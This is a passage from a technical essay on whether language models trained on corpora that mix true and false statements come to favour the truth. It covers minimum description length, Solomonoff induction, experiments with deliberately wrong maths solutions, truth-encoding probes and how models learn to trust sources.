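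Later work suggests that the change inside the model can be very simple. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) finds that adding one learned set of numbers to a model's internal activity can produce the same inferences as fine-tuning. In the task about cities, adding these numbers where the code name appeared was enough. They plausibly move the model's representation of "City 50337" towards the one it already has for Paris. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for models that describe behaviour they learned from fine-tuning.

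The ability to connect scattered statements can also lead a model to false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes both correct and invented inferences in five language models to the same tendency to associate things that occur together. A model might infer that someone who lives in France speaks French. If the few French residents in its new training data also happened to play chess, it might infer just as readily that this person plays chess.

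The documents about City 50337 also could not all have been wrong about which city it was, because the code name appeared nowhere else. If every distance had been measured from Rome, City 50337 would have been Rome. The experiment therefore does not show what a model would conclude if scattered measurements pointed to one answer while most documents stated another.

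## Whether a true account is shorter than a catalogue of errors

When documents contradict one another, a model can store the contents of each, or it can store a theory that accounts for many of them. Premise 4 is that the true theory usually takes less space to store, because there are many ways of being wrong and the model must record each mistake separately. Testing this requires a way to measure how much space a theory takes.

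### Prediction as compression

Any model that gives probabilities for the next token can compress text with a method called arithmetic coding. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that actually came first, divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. If the first token had a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the interval left after both is 1/8 wide. Identifying a number inside it takes about $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, which is the sum of the losses on the two tokens (1 bit and 2 bits). Anyone with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions and checking which share contains the number at each step.

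The compressed file is therefore less than two bits longer than the model's total loss on the text, however long the text is. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that pretraining already trains a model to compress. Using Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip.

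*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models' benchmark scores rise linearly with how well they compress text. But people wrote the benchmark questions and knew the answers, so this result supports the weak conclusion at most.

### Counting the theory as well as the data

The 8.9% figure doesn't include the size of the model. Llama 2's parameters take up about 14 gigabytes, and the compressed Wikipedia text can't be decompressed without them. When Delétang and colleagues included the parameters, the compressed file was 14 times the size of the original.

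The minimum description length principle counts both parts. If $H$ is a theory and $D$ is the data, the best theory is the one with the smallest

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the theory and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to encode the data with its help. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Newton's law turns the heights into times with a short formula, so only small deviations remain to be recorded. A formula complicated enough to reproduce every deviation would cost more to state than it saved.

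In this example, a true law gives a short description, but the principle does not require the best theory to be true. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that the principle treats probability models as languages for expressing useful properties of the data, without assuming that any model generated the data. Here the data are documents, so a theory is useful if it helps to encode what people wrote.

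Ordinary pretraining doesn't minimise the whole sum either. It minimises only $L(D \mid H)$, and developers fix the number of parameters in advance, so the loss doesn't directly penalise a model for using them to memorise mistakes. The penalty is indirect, because parameters are scarce compared with text. At two bytes each, the 70 billion parameters of the largest Chinchilla model come to 0.8 bits for each of its 1.4 trillion training tokens, whereas its loss was about 2.7 bits per token. A model that small can't memorise everything, and capacity used for random errors isn't available for anything else.

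Another way to measure the theory's length avoids sending the parameters. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first passage with the untrained network, the receiver decodes it, both networks train on it, and they go on to the next. The total length is the length of the training program plus the loss on each passage when it was sent. Finzi and colleagues use this to estimate how much structure a network has learned, by adding up how far the loss on each token was above the final loss. Pretraining resembles this procedure when it goes through most of the text only once. On this measure, a theory is short if the network learns it quickly, which may not be the same as being short in a programming language.

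### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that prefers short theories by design. It considers every predictor that someone could write as a computer program and averages their predictions, starting each program of $\ell$ bits with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times its weight. Programs that predict badly lose weight as the data come in. If $q(x)$ is the probability that program $q$ gives to the data $x$, the ideal predictor gives

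$$S(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,q(x) \qquad\text{so that}\qquad -\log_2 S(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. The ideal predictor's total loss therefore never exceeds that of program $q$ by more than $\ell(q)$ bits, however much data there is. If a 1,000-bit program could predict a trillion sums perfectly, the ideal predictor would lose at most 1,000 bits on all of them together. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) express this in terms of mistakes: if a program of $N$ bits produced the data, the ideal predictor makes fewer than $N$ errors and then predicts perfectly.

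No computer can run this predictor. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Given any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the program considers no more than 50% likely. Another program could produce this sequence, but the first program will never learn it.

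Even with unlimited computing power, the ideal predictor would converge on the process that produced its data, which for text includes the writers. On the question about knuckles and arthritis, it would eventually give the false answer a probability of 70%, as any perfect predictor of that corpus would. The shortest program that outputs everything people have written might well contain an accurate account of joints, but only if that account made the program shorter.

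Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's universal predictor, using the output of randomly generated programs as training data. Larger networks came closer to universal prediction, and on one family of random sources the largest matched the best possible predictor. Their theory relies on short programs being common in the training data, so that a network that fits the data also becomes biased toward them, but human writing was not produced by sampling random programs.

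Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary language model training has the same effect. For any text, they construct a program out of the model, the compressed text and a random seed. Lower loss makes the compressed text shorter, so the program contributes more to Solomonoff's sum. However, their proof treats the model's parameters as part of the computer that runs the program, so the parameters don't add to the program's length. The proof therefore counts only the length of the encoded data, while premise 4 is about the length of the theory.

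Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that training fits whatever probabilities the data supply and adds no preference for short programs. They tested 26 versions of language models on streams of digits that simple programs could produce, and compared them with a crude method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A Solomonoff-style average that gives this method a tenth of its weight can never fall more than $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting method and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Streams of digits are a strange test for a language model, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text, but it counts against the idea that any well-trained model is close to the Solomonoff ideal.

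### Ten thousand sums

Suppose training did find the shortest description. Whether that description would favour the truth depends on the kind of error in the corpus.

A larger version of the earlier corpus of additions could contain answers to 10,000 different sums. Each sum has about 1,000 possible answers, so specifying one takes $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 9.97$ bits. In this example, the rule for addition takes 1,000 bits to state, and 10% of the answers are wrong.

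| What the description contains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|
| Every answer separately | 99,700 |
| The true rule and a list of random errors | 15,700 |
| The true rule, one false rule, and a list of the answers that follow the false one | 5,800 |
| Both rules, if the writer's identity shows which is in use | 1,100 |

If the errors are random, the description needs 1,000 bits for the rule, 4,690 to mark which 1,000 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, and 9,970 to specify the wrong answers. Marking takes 0.469 bits per sum, the entropy of an event that happens one time in ten. If the wrong answers all come from forgetting to carry, a false rule that takes 100 bits to add can replace the 9,970. If the same writers always forget to carry, and the context shows who is writing, the 4,690 bits for marking are also unnecessary.

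Premise 4 holds up very well when errors are random. The true rule saves 8.5 bits on each sum, so after about 118 sums it has saved as many bits as it takes to state. Even if 70% of the answers were random errors, using the rule would reduce the total from 99,700 bits to about 79,600. This is the same advantage that a vote has over scattered mistakes, and it supports the weak conclusion.

When the errors follow a rule, the shortest description of the text contains both the true rule and the mistaken one, with a way of telling when each applies, but nothing in it marks either rule as correct. If 90% of the writers forgot to carry and 10% remembered, the description would have the same structure, and about the same length if the two rules are equally easy to state. If everyone forgot, the description would not include the true rule.

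This reasoning applies to the best description, which a trained network may not find. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) built experiments on random and coherent errors around this reasoning, but came to regard compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they had measured.

### False systems and their patches

A coherent false system can be as short as the truth, and the rule for adding without carrying may be shorter than the rule for ordinary addition. Length depends on the language used to state the rule. In a programming language with a built-in command for adding without carrying, the false rule would take a few bits and the true one many more. Grünwald explains that switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest description of any data by no more than a fixed amount, which hardly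 matters when there is a lot of data. But the change can still determine which of two rules of similar length is shorter. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that Solomonoff's method gives no objective standard of simplicity, because length depends on the language and computable approximations of the method lose the guarantee of learning every pattern.

A defender of premise 4 has a good answer, which is to point to text like the shopkeepers' crate counts, which give the real totals even if everyone forgets to carry when adding on paper. A description with only the false rule needs a patch of about 10 bits for each count that doesn't fit it. If the true rule takes 100 bits to add, it is shorter than the patches once there are eleven of them. The true rule would also apply to change from a till, lengths of fencing and ages on gravestones, while the false rule would need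 more patches for each.

Many false scientific theories needed extra assumptions to fit the evidence. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Metals get heavier when they burn, so some defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. In fact, a burning metal combines with oxygen from the air, and the added oxygen accounts for the added weight. The same account covers rusting and breathing.

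The shopkeepers' counts make the true rule worth storing, but the description still needs the false one to predict the written sums. Believers also write patches themselves. A model that predicts a defender of phlogiston has to encode the claim about negative weight, so that patch adds the same length to the description whether or not phlogiston exists. The patches count against a false system only where text follows the facts and its writers did not adjust it to fit their theory. Premise 5 addresses how much of a corpus is like that.

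### Simple theories and small amounts of data

A false theory can also give the shorter account when the truth is complicated and there is too little data to justify the extra complexity. Many people believe that every fourth year is a leap year. The actual rule leaves out years that end a century unless they are divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year but 2000 was. The two rules agree for every year from 1901 to 2099, so in a corpus that mentioned only those years, the false rule would make no mistakes and would be shorter than the true one.

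In general, the true theory gives the shorter total once the number of observations exceeds

$$\frac{L(\text{true theory}) - L(\text{false theory})}{\text{bits saved per observation}}$$

Suppose it takes 20 bits to state the exception that most century years are not leap years. A model without the exception that is 99% sure 1900 had a 29 February needs 6.6 extra bits to encode each diary that goes straight from 28 February to 1 March that year. With three such diaries or fewer, the shortest total description therefore uses the false rule, and with four or more it uses the true one.

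Grünwald doesn't regard this as a defect, because he treats choosing simple models when data are scarce as a strategy for learning, not as a claim that simple models are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg similarly doubts that Solomonoff's method justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

A defender can reply that language models train on trillions of tokens, so a true theory has many chances to shorten the description of the text by more than the theory's own length. This argument is convincing for arithmetic or the calendar, but much less so for a rare disease or the history of a small town, where the relevant text may fill only a few pages.

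Real models may also fall furthest short of ideal ones on rare subjects. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor trained on a mixture of sources, where a source with weight $w$ supplies a fraction $w$ of the training sequences. On a sequence from that source, the ideal predictor for the mixture loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than a predictor that knew the source from the start. For a source that supplies one sequence in a million, that is about 20 bits. If a real predictor's average loss is $\eta$ bits per sequence above the ideal, its extra loss on that source can be on the order of $\eta/w$ bits. For the same one-in-a-million source, an $\eta$ of 0.001 bits would give 1,000 bits.

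Li and Teng prove that losses of this order can occur, even though the extra loss averaged over all the sources is just $\eta$. A model could therefore compress the corpus almost perfectly and still miss a short, true theory of a rare subject. Li and Teng suggest giving such subjects a larger share of the training data, but a developer would first have to decide which subjects matter.

### True theories that take too long to use

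Some true theories, such as how to count letters, are short to state but take many steps to apply. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", and it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

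A scientific theory can be short to state but very hard to use. The equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page and in principle account for most of chemistry, but solving them exactly for a large molecule is far beyond any computer. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two fluids mixing, where simple laws produce swirls that only a vast calculation could reproduce. To predict text about either subject, a model would need shortcuts that take more bits to store than the laws.

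The substitute that takes less computation may also be false. "Heavy things fall faster" is wrong as a law of nature, but it gives the right answer for a stone and a leaf without any calculation of air resistance. Using it might make sense for a predictor with little time for each token.

The defender can answer that most rules of thumb are true enough within their range, and that a predictor with more computing time has more theories to choose from. In the framework of Finzi and colleagues, allowing more time can never make the shortest usable description longer. R1's success with the letters suggests that writing out intermediate steps helps in practice. But in pretraining, where premise 4 is supposed to operate, a model usually has to predict the next token of a document whose writer left those steps out, so a theory that needs many steps may do little to improve the model's predictions.

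### Facts without a pattern

Arbitrary facts such as birthdays can't be compressed, so a list of true birthdays is as long as a list of false ones. Each birthday takes $\log_2 365 \approx 8.5$ bits, so a million people's birthdays take about 8.5 million bits.

Kalai and colleagues show that such facts lead base models to make errors even if the training text contains none. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next item will be new at roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. About 20% of further birthday statements would then be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model that matches the style of its training text will still give dates for these people, and almost all of those dates will be wrong.

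Their theorem makes this precise. If $N$ is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. With 100 million examples and a 20% share, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, less $\delta$. With a million examples it is only about 8%, so the familiar rule that the error rate is at least the share seen once needs a lot of data before the theorem fully supports it.

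These errors don't come from a false theory, and a model can avoid them by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues stress that the errors are inevitable only for base models, since a system that looked up known answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. Their argument also doesn't set a minimum rate of such errors for facts that appear many times in the training data, such as Einstein's birthday.

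The difficulty for the strong conclusion is that no general theory can correct an arbitrary fact that every source has wrong. The defender's best reply is that even an arbitrary fact can have consequences, as the date of the flood did for the repair bills. But if everyone copied a person's birthday from one mistaken register, and nobody ever mentioned a party, a star sign or an age, using the true date would not make an account of the text any shorter.

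## What models learn from corpora that mix true and false answers

Premise 4 can be tested with small networks. If it holds, a network trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers should come to favour the right ones when the wrong ones are scattered, but not when they all follow one short rule. Krestnikov tested this in more than 500 training runs, most of them on school mathematics.

### Each problem once right and once wrong

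Krestnikov's main corpus has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. Every problem appears twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marks which is which. One problem is to simplify $3(2x+5)-4x$. The right solution expands the bracket to $6x+15$ and ends with $2x+15$. In the version of the corpus with random errors, the wrong solution contains a slip, such as simplifying $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$. In the version with a coherent false rule, every wrong solution to this type of problem multiplies only the first term in the bracket, so $3(2x+5)$ becomes $6x+5$.

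Transformers with 3.5 to 86 million parameters learned to predict these texts one character at a time. The first version of the paper scored them by comparing the right solution to a problem with one wrong solution and counting how often the right one had the lower loss. When the errors were random, the largest networks gave the right solution the lower loss in 87% of pairs.

A model with no preference for the truth could do even better than this. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are right, and the other half are split equally among ten wrong answers. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. In every comparison with a wrong answer, the right answer is ten times as likely, although the model still gives half of its probability to errors.

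The latest version of the paper therefore lists every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, and adds up their probabilities. If $q$ is the probability that the network gives to a solution, the score is

$$\text{share} = \frac{q(\text{right})}{q(\text{right}) + \sum_i q(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A network that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus now scores 50%. The two methods give very different impressions of the networks trained on random errors:

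| Parameters | Pairs won by the right solution | Summed share of the right solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

A network that is bad at algebra gives wrong answers some probability because it can't compute the right one, so the low shares in the smaller networks don't mean that they favored errors. Krestnikov checked this with networks trained only on correct answers, which should score 100%. Those with 86 million parameters scored 99.7%, but those with 3.5 million scored only 64.1%.

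### How much the right answers gain

In a model with 86 million parameters, the right solution had a share of 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against one coherent false rule. On another corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the shares were 59.4% and 50.1%. The results match the direction premise 4 predicts in both cases, but the right solution's share against random errors is only about nine points above 50%.

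A network that predicted the corpus perfectly would score exactly 50% whatever the errors were like, because half of the solutions are wrong, so even those nine points don't come from better prediction. Some of the gain may also come from the measure, which counts only the wrong answers that the generator can produce. A network that can't predict random errors exactly may assign some probability to other wrong answers, which the measure leaves out.

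The advantage persisted when errors were more common. With four random errors for every right solution, a network with no preference would give the right one a 20% share, but the actual share was 36.1%. The type of error matters more to a user who sees only the model's most probable answer. When Krestnikov had the largest networks write out solutions this way, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a coherent false rule. Some of this gap arises because scattered wrong answers compete with one another, as candidates do when they split a vote.

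When false answers follow a coherent rule, the networks prefer whichever answer is more common in the training data. Pairwise scoring is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest networks preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Krestnikov found no sign that the networks favored the truth in ordinary prose either. After training on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had names and other details consistently swapped for false ones, the networks preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs.

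### Predictable errors

The first version of the paper claimed that the preference for right answers grows as the false system takes longer to describe. Its evidence was that right solutions won 47% of pairs against one false rule but 88% against a mixture of ten. However, ten rules also produce more wrong answers to each problem, so each one is easier to beat. On the summed share, the right solution fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten, so Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

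A later experiment suggests that the result depends on whether the network can predict which wrong answer will appear. Krestnikov made wrong answers to multiplication problems by adding a number from a fixed list of ten, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. If the entry for 7 were 4, for example, then 12 × 17 could come out as 208 instead of 204. Other versions chose the entry by rules that were harder to learn. The table gives the results for networks with 474 million parameters, on problems that were not in their training data.

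| What determines the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| One coherent rule | 49.9% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| The last digits of two numbers added together | 49.2% |
| The last digits of three numbers added together | 48.8% |
| All the numbers in the problem added together, which no network learned to use | 54.8% |

A selector based on all the numbers follows a fixed rule, but its results are effectively random to a network that can't learn that rule, and the right answer gained about as much as it did with random selection. With the easiest selector, the last digit of one number, the right answer's share fell below the neutral 50%. The difference persisted at 3.08 billion parameters, where the share was 56.6% with random selection and 43.7% with the last-digit selector.

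Compared with only the wrong answer that the selector picked, the right answer still had 65% of the probability, so the 43% doesn't show a preference for falsehood. The rest of the loss came from other wrong answers in the pool. The two corpora contained different problems, so the networks may also have been less sure of the right answer because they were worse at multiplication.

Krestnikov withdrew two other claims from the first version. One was that models prefer right answers less often than chance when the errors are coherent, an effect that arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The other was that models of every size prefer right answers to random errors.

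One coherent rule did lose probability. It changed the answers by a single stored constant, and the right answer's share against it was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter networks and higher in the smaller ones. Nobody has explained why this rule did worse than the others.

The false rules that survived could contradict each other. In one corpus, wrong additions were always one too high and wrong subtractions always two too low, so subtracting a number no longer undid adding it. Models trained on it still preferred the right solution in only 49% of pairs. This is unsurprising if training only rewards predicting the answers, but would be surprising if it favored the most coherent account of arithmetic.

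It is unclear whether compression explains any of these results. Krestnikov compressed the right and wrong solutions with gzip and found that the networks did better in pairs where the wrong ones were harder to compress. But mixing in more false rules makes the errors more numerous as well as harder to compress, and having more errors inflates the pairwise score. The relationship disappeared when Krestnikov used the summed share for the corpora with several rules. The experiment with the table can't separate the two explanations either, because selectors that a network can learn are more predictable and also take less space to store.

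In another experiment, Krestnikov took texts with a coherent false rule and added checks that drew on other kinds of problem. These checks do roughly what the shopkeepers' crate counts do for people who forget to carry. With them, the right solution came out ahead in 71% of pairs in the smallest networks, up from 47%. This is encouraging for premise 5, but Krestnikov did not measure the summed share, so the true effect could be much smaller.

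### One bit for true or false

Krestnikov's problems stand alone, so a wrong answer to one doesn't help predict whether the next will be wrong. But in ordinary writing, someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to think the earth is flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false. This truth co-occurrence hypothesis resembles the persona hypothesis, but doesn't require reliable and unreliable writers to differ in style.

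To check whether falsehoods cluster, the researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event was certain. They classed about 71,000 events as certainly true or certainly false, 2.1% of them as false. Two events from the same article were both classed as false about twice as often as chance would predict.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because annotations of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The strike did not go ahead", the strike would be labelled "certainly false", but the sentence may well be true. The clustering could mean only that some articles contain many denials.

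If falsehoods do cluster, a model can reduce its loss by working out whether it is in a true passage or a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the saving for an artificial corpus in which each example contains two statements, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. In a fraction $\rho$ of examples, both answers are right. In the others, a program picks both at random. Suppose a model has memorised the right answers. If it also uses the first statement to tell which kind of example it is reading, then with a large number of possible answers it saves

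$$H_2(\rho) = \rho\log_2\frac{1}{\rho} + (1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

bits on the second answer. This is the binary entropy of $\rho$. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the examples are true, and falls to 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Marking the errors among the ten thousand sums cost the same 0.47 bits each, but here the first answer largely gives the mark away.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on this corpus and worked out how it used the first statement. Before predicting the second answer, the transformer combines its activity for the first subject with its activity for the stated answer. The two largely cancel if the stated answer matches the one it has memorised, and leave a large remainder if it doesn't.

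The network then rescales its activity to a standard size, a step called normalisation. A true statement leaves little remainder, so the memorised answer to the second question stands out and the network predicts it confidently. After a false statement, the remainder makes up much of the rescaled activity, so the prediction is less certain. The rescaled activity also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. The researchers prove that no linear probe could separate them in their simplified network without normalisation.

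Training went through two phases. With 512 subjects and 99% true examples, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 steps, but it still predicted the memorised answer even after a false statement. After about 7,500 steps, or nearly a million examples, a probe suddenly became able to distinguish true statements from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false statements. The second phase began later when false statements were rarer. When there were none, networks with all their parameters trained never learned the distinction, so a corpus with every error removed might not teach it.

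Large models show some of the same behaviour. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the right completion of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the model's activations along the direction that separates true from false usually made the right completion more likely again. Judging by versions saved during training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia also learned most of its facts before the effect of false context had fully developed, but the phases overlapped. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia, so large models may separate true from false in some other way.

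In the toy corpus, the "true" answer is the most frequent one for each subject. If the program had paired France with Rome in 99% of the examples, the network would have treated "Paris" as the false answer. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that earlier probing studies found in language models in much the same way, as agreement with the majority of the training data.

The majority answer to the question about knuckles is false, and the toy network's mechanism could reinforce it, because an accurate page would make the network more confident in whatever it had memorised. To avoid this, a model would have to learn what reliable writers say about knuckles and give that more weight than what everyone else says.

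### Learning which sources to trust

Models can learn to give some sources more weight. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on questions about famous people, most of whom appeared under invented names. Separate statements linked an invented name to a real one, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings that marked its source.

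One source always identified names correctly, and the other always got them wrong. If the reliable source said that xyz was Cleopatra, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names from both sources, without any questions and answers about those names. The model learned to predict both sets of statements equally well, and nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating them differently. Yet it later answered questions about the new names more accurately if the reliable source had introduced them.

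The effect was small when the questions resembled those in training and larger when they were directly about who a name referred to. It became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared, more weakly, in a tiny network trained from scratch on numbers, so it doesn't depend on what a model has learned about trust from ordinary text.

A source's reputation could also outweigh the evidence about a particular statement. In one version, the reliable source was right about 95% of names and the unreliable one about 5%. The model made more use of the reliable source's mistakes than of the unreliable source's correct statements, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted those mistakes.

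The model may have learned to distrust the bad source rather than to trust the good one. When the researchers introduced a third source label that the model had never seen, it did better on direct questions about names from this new source than about names from the reliable one. They can't explain this result. When they combined the two stages of training, the model did better on names from the reliable source than on names from the new one.

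*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this result and a similar one from 2023 as a kind of inference, in which the model concludes that a source is reliable because that would explain why other text agrees with it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a more mechanical possibility. During training, the parameter changes that help predict a reliable statement tend to be similar to those that help answer questions about it, so learning the statement also improves the answers. When the model answered a question, their probes could not identify which source had introduced the name. A source's reliability therefore seems to affect what the model learns during training, and the model probably doesn't look up the source when it answers.

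Learned trust could help a model adopt a correct minority view. If a textbook agrees with thousands of other documents about bones, muscles and inflammation, a model might absorb more of the textbook's claims about knuckles, even if forum posts with the opposite view are far more common. But a source gains trust by helping to predict other text, so if the other text shares an error, sources that repeat the error will appear more reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could gain trust this way. And since the model still needs some source to be right, learned trust can support only the weak conclusion.

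All of these results come from toy data, and a more recent study casts doubt on how well they carry over to ordinary documents. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on documents that described a claim and flagged it as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents repeated the warning many times or came from a supposedly unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. One of the six claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran was an Olympic sprinter. Even when the documents gave a specific correction, such as who actually won the race, the models still affirmed the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

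The results may differ because the labels had not been equally useful for prediction. The random strings had already helped the model predict the answers to thousands of questions. A sentence warning that a document is false does little to help predict the rest of the document, which still describes the false claim in detail. An informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong fits this explanation. *gabeorosan s shortform* found that a flat denial mostly had no effect on models' belief in the false facts, but that belief was significantly lower if the document was the work of a known fiction author or if a credible expert rejected it. Cues like these are more common in ordinary text and may have helped with prediction during pretraining.

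Models are also uneven at judging sources when a user gives them several documents. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models could identify fabricated statistics 76–100% of the time when assessing a study's methodology by itself, but did not use this ability when combining several sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 openly available models on conflicting documents. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference.

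## Which kinds of text reward knowing the facts

If enough repetition can make a model side with a less credible source, an error that writers share is hard to correct, because it is the claim they repeat most. To correct it, the model must learn from text whose wording depends on the facts, whatever the writers believe. Premise 5 is that the corpus contains enough such text.

Text is causally grounded in a fact if its wording would have been different had the fact been different. It is belief-dominated if its wording follows what writers believe and would have been the same whatever the fact was. The same document can be grounded in one fact and belief-dominated about another. For example, a pharmacist's sales ledger for a cough syrup is grounded in how many bottles people bought. But if people bought the syrup because of its reputation, the ledger would be the same whether or not the syrup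 cured coughs.

### The reward in bits

The reward for knowing a fact is the amount by which it lowers the best achievable loss. Information theory calls this the mutual information between the fact $F$ and the text $T$, given the context $C$:

$$I(F;T \mid C) = H(T \mid C) - H(T \mid F, C)$$

Here $H(T \mid C)$ is the expected loss of a perfect predictor that has only the context, and $H(T \mid F, C)$ is its expected loss when it also has the fact. The context is everything else the predictor can use, including the kind of document.

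Suppose the fact is whether it rained during a battle, and rain was as likely as not. Soldiers who were there wrote letters, each of which is right about the weather 95% of the time. Predicting what a letter says about the weather takes 1 bit without knowing the fact and an average of 0.29 bits with it, so the reward for knowing is 0.71 bits. Later chroniclers all copied a legend that it rained, and would have done so whatever the weather had been, so knowing the weather saves nothing on a chronicle. If a fifth of the documents are letters and the rest are chronicles, the average reward is 0.14 bits per document.

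| Source of the document | Reward for knowing the fact (bits) |
|---|---|
| Witnesses who are right 95% of the time | 0.71 |
| Witnesses who are right 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Witnesses who are right 60% of the time | 0.03 |
| Witnesses who are right 5% of the time | 0.71 |
| Copies of a tradition | 0 |

Witnesses who are nearly always wrong carry as much information as witnesses who are nearly always right, because mutual information measures how closely the text depends on the fact, regardless of its accuracy.

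Over a thousand documents, a model that stores whether it rained at the battle saves about 143 bits, or 0.14 bits per document, compared with one that starts each letter not knowing. The first model can work out the weather from the first few letters. The saving is just as large if the battle was dry, even though 81% of the documents then say that it rained. If the model can't tell letters from chronicles, the saving drops to about 0.08 bits per document.

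This example is an easy case for premise 5, because the witnesses wrote about the weather and mostly got it right. When witnesses all make the same error, the only evidence of the truth is indirect, such as repair bills for the flood.

### From tide gauges to folk remedies

The log of a tide gauge depends on the facts about as directly as text can. Even if the gauge is badly calibrated, its readings rise and fall with the sea, whatever anyone believes. Programs followed by their output are similar, because the computer prints what the code produces even if the programmer expected something else. Match results and price tables also record facts, though a price is a fact about what people will pay, which depends on their beliefs about the product.

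Knowing the facts does little to help a model predict folk remedies and doctrine. People who say that you should starve a fever learned the saying from other people, and would repeat it even if the opposite were true. Rumours may start out grounded in fact, but retelling soon distorts them. Suppose a witness is right 95% of the time and each retelling reverses the story 10% of the time. After five retellings, the benefit of knowing the fact when predicting the story has fallen from 0.71 bits to 0.06.

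A lot of useful text depends partly on the facts and partly on the writer's beliefs. For example, a doctor's note from 1800 might read, "Pulse 120. Bled twelve ounces to relieve the excess of blood. Died on the fifth day." The pulse, the quantity of blood and the day of death record what happened, while the "excess of blood" comes from the doctor's theory. The doctor also chose what to measure based on that theory. The note gives no temperature because few doctors of the time thought it worth taking.

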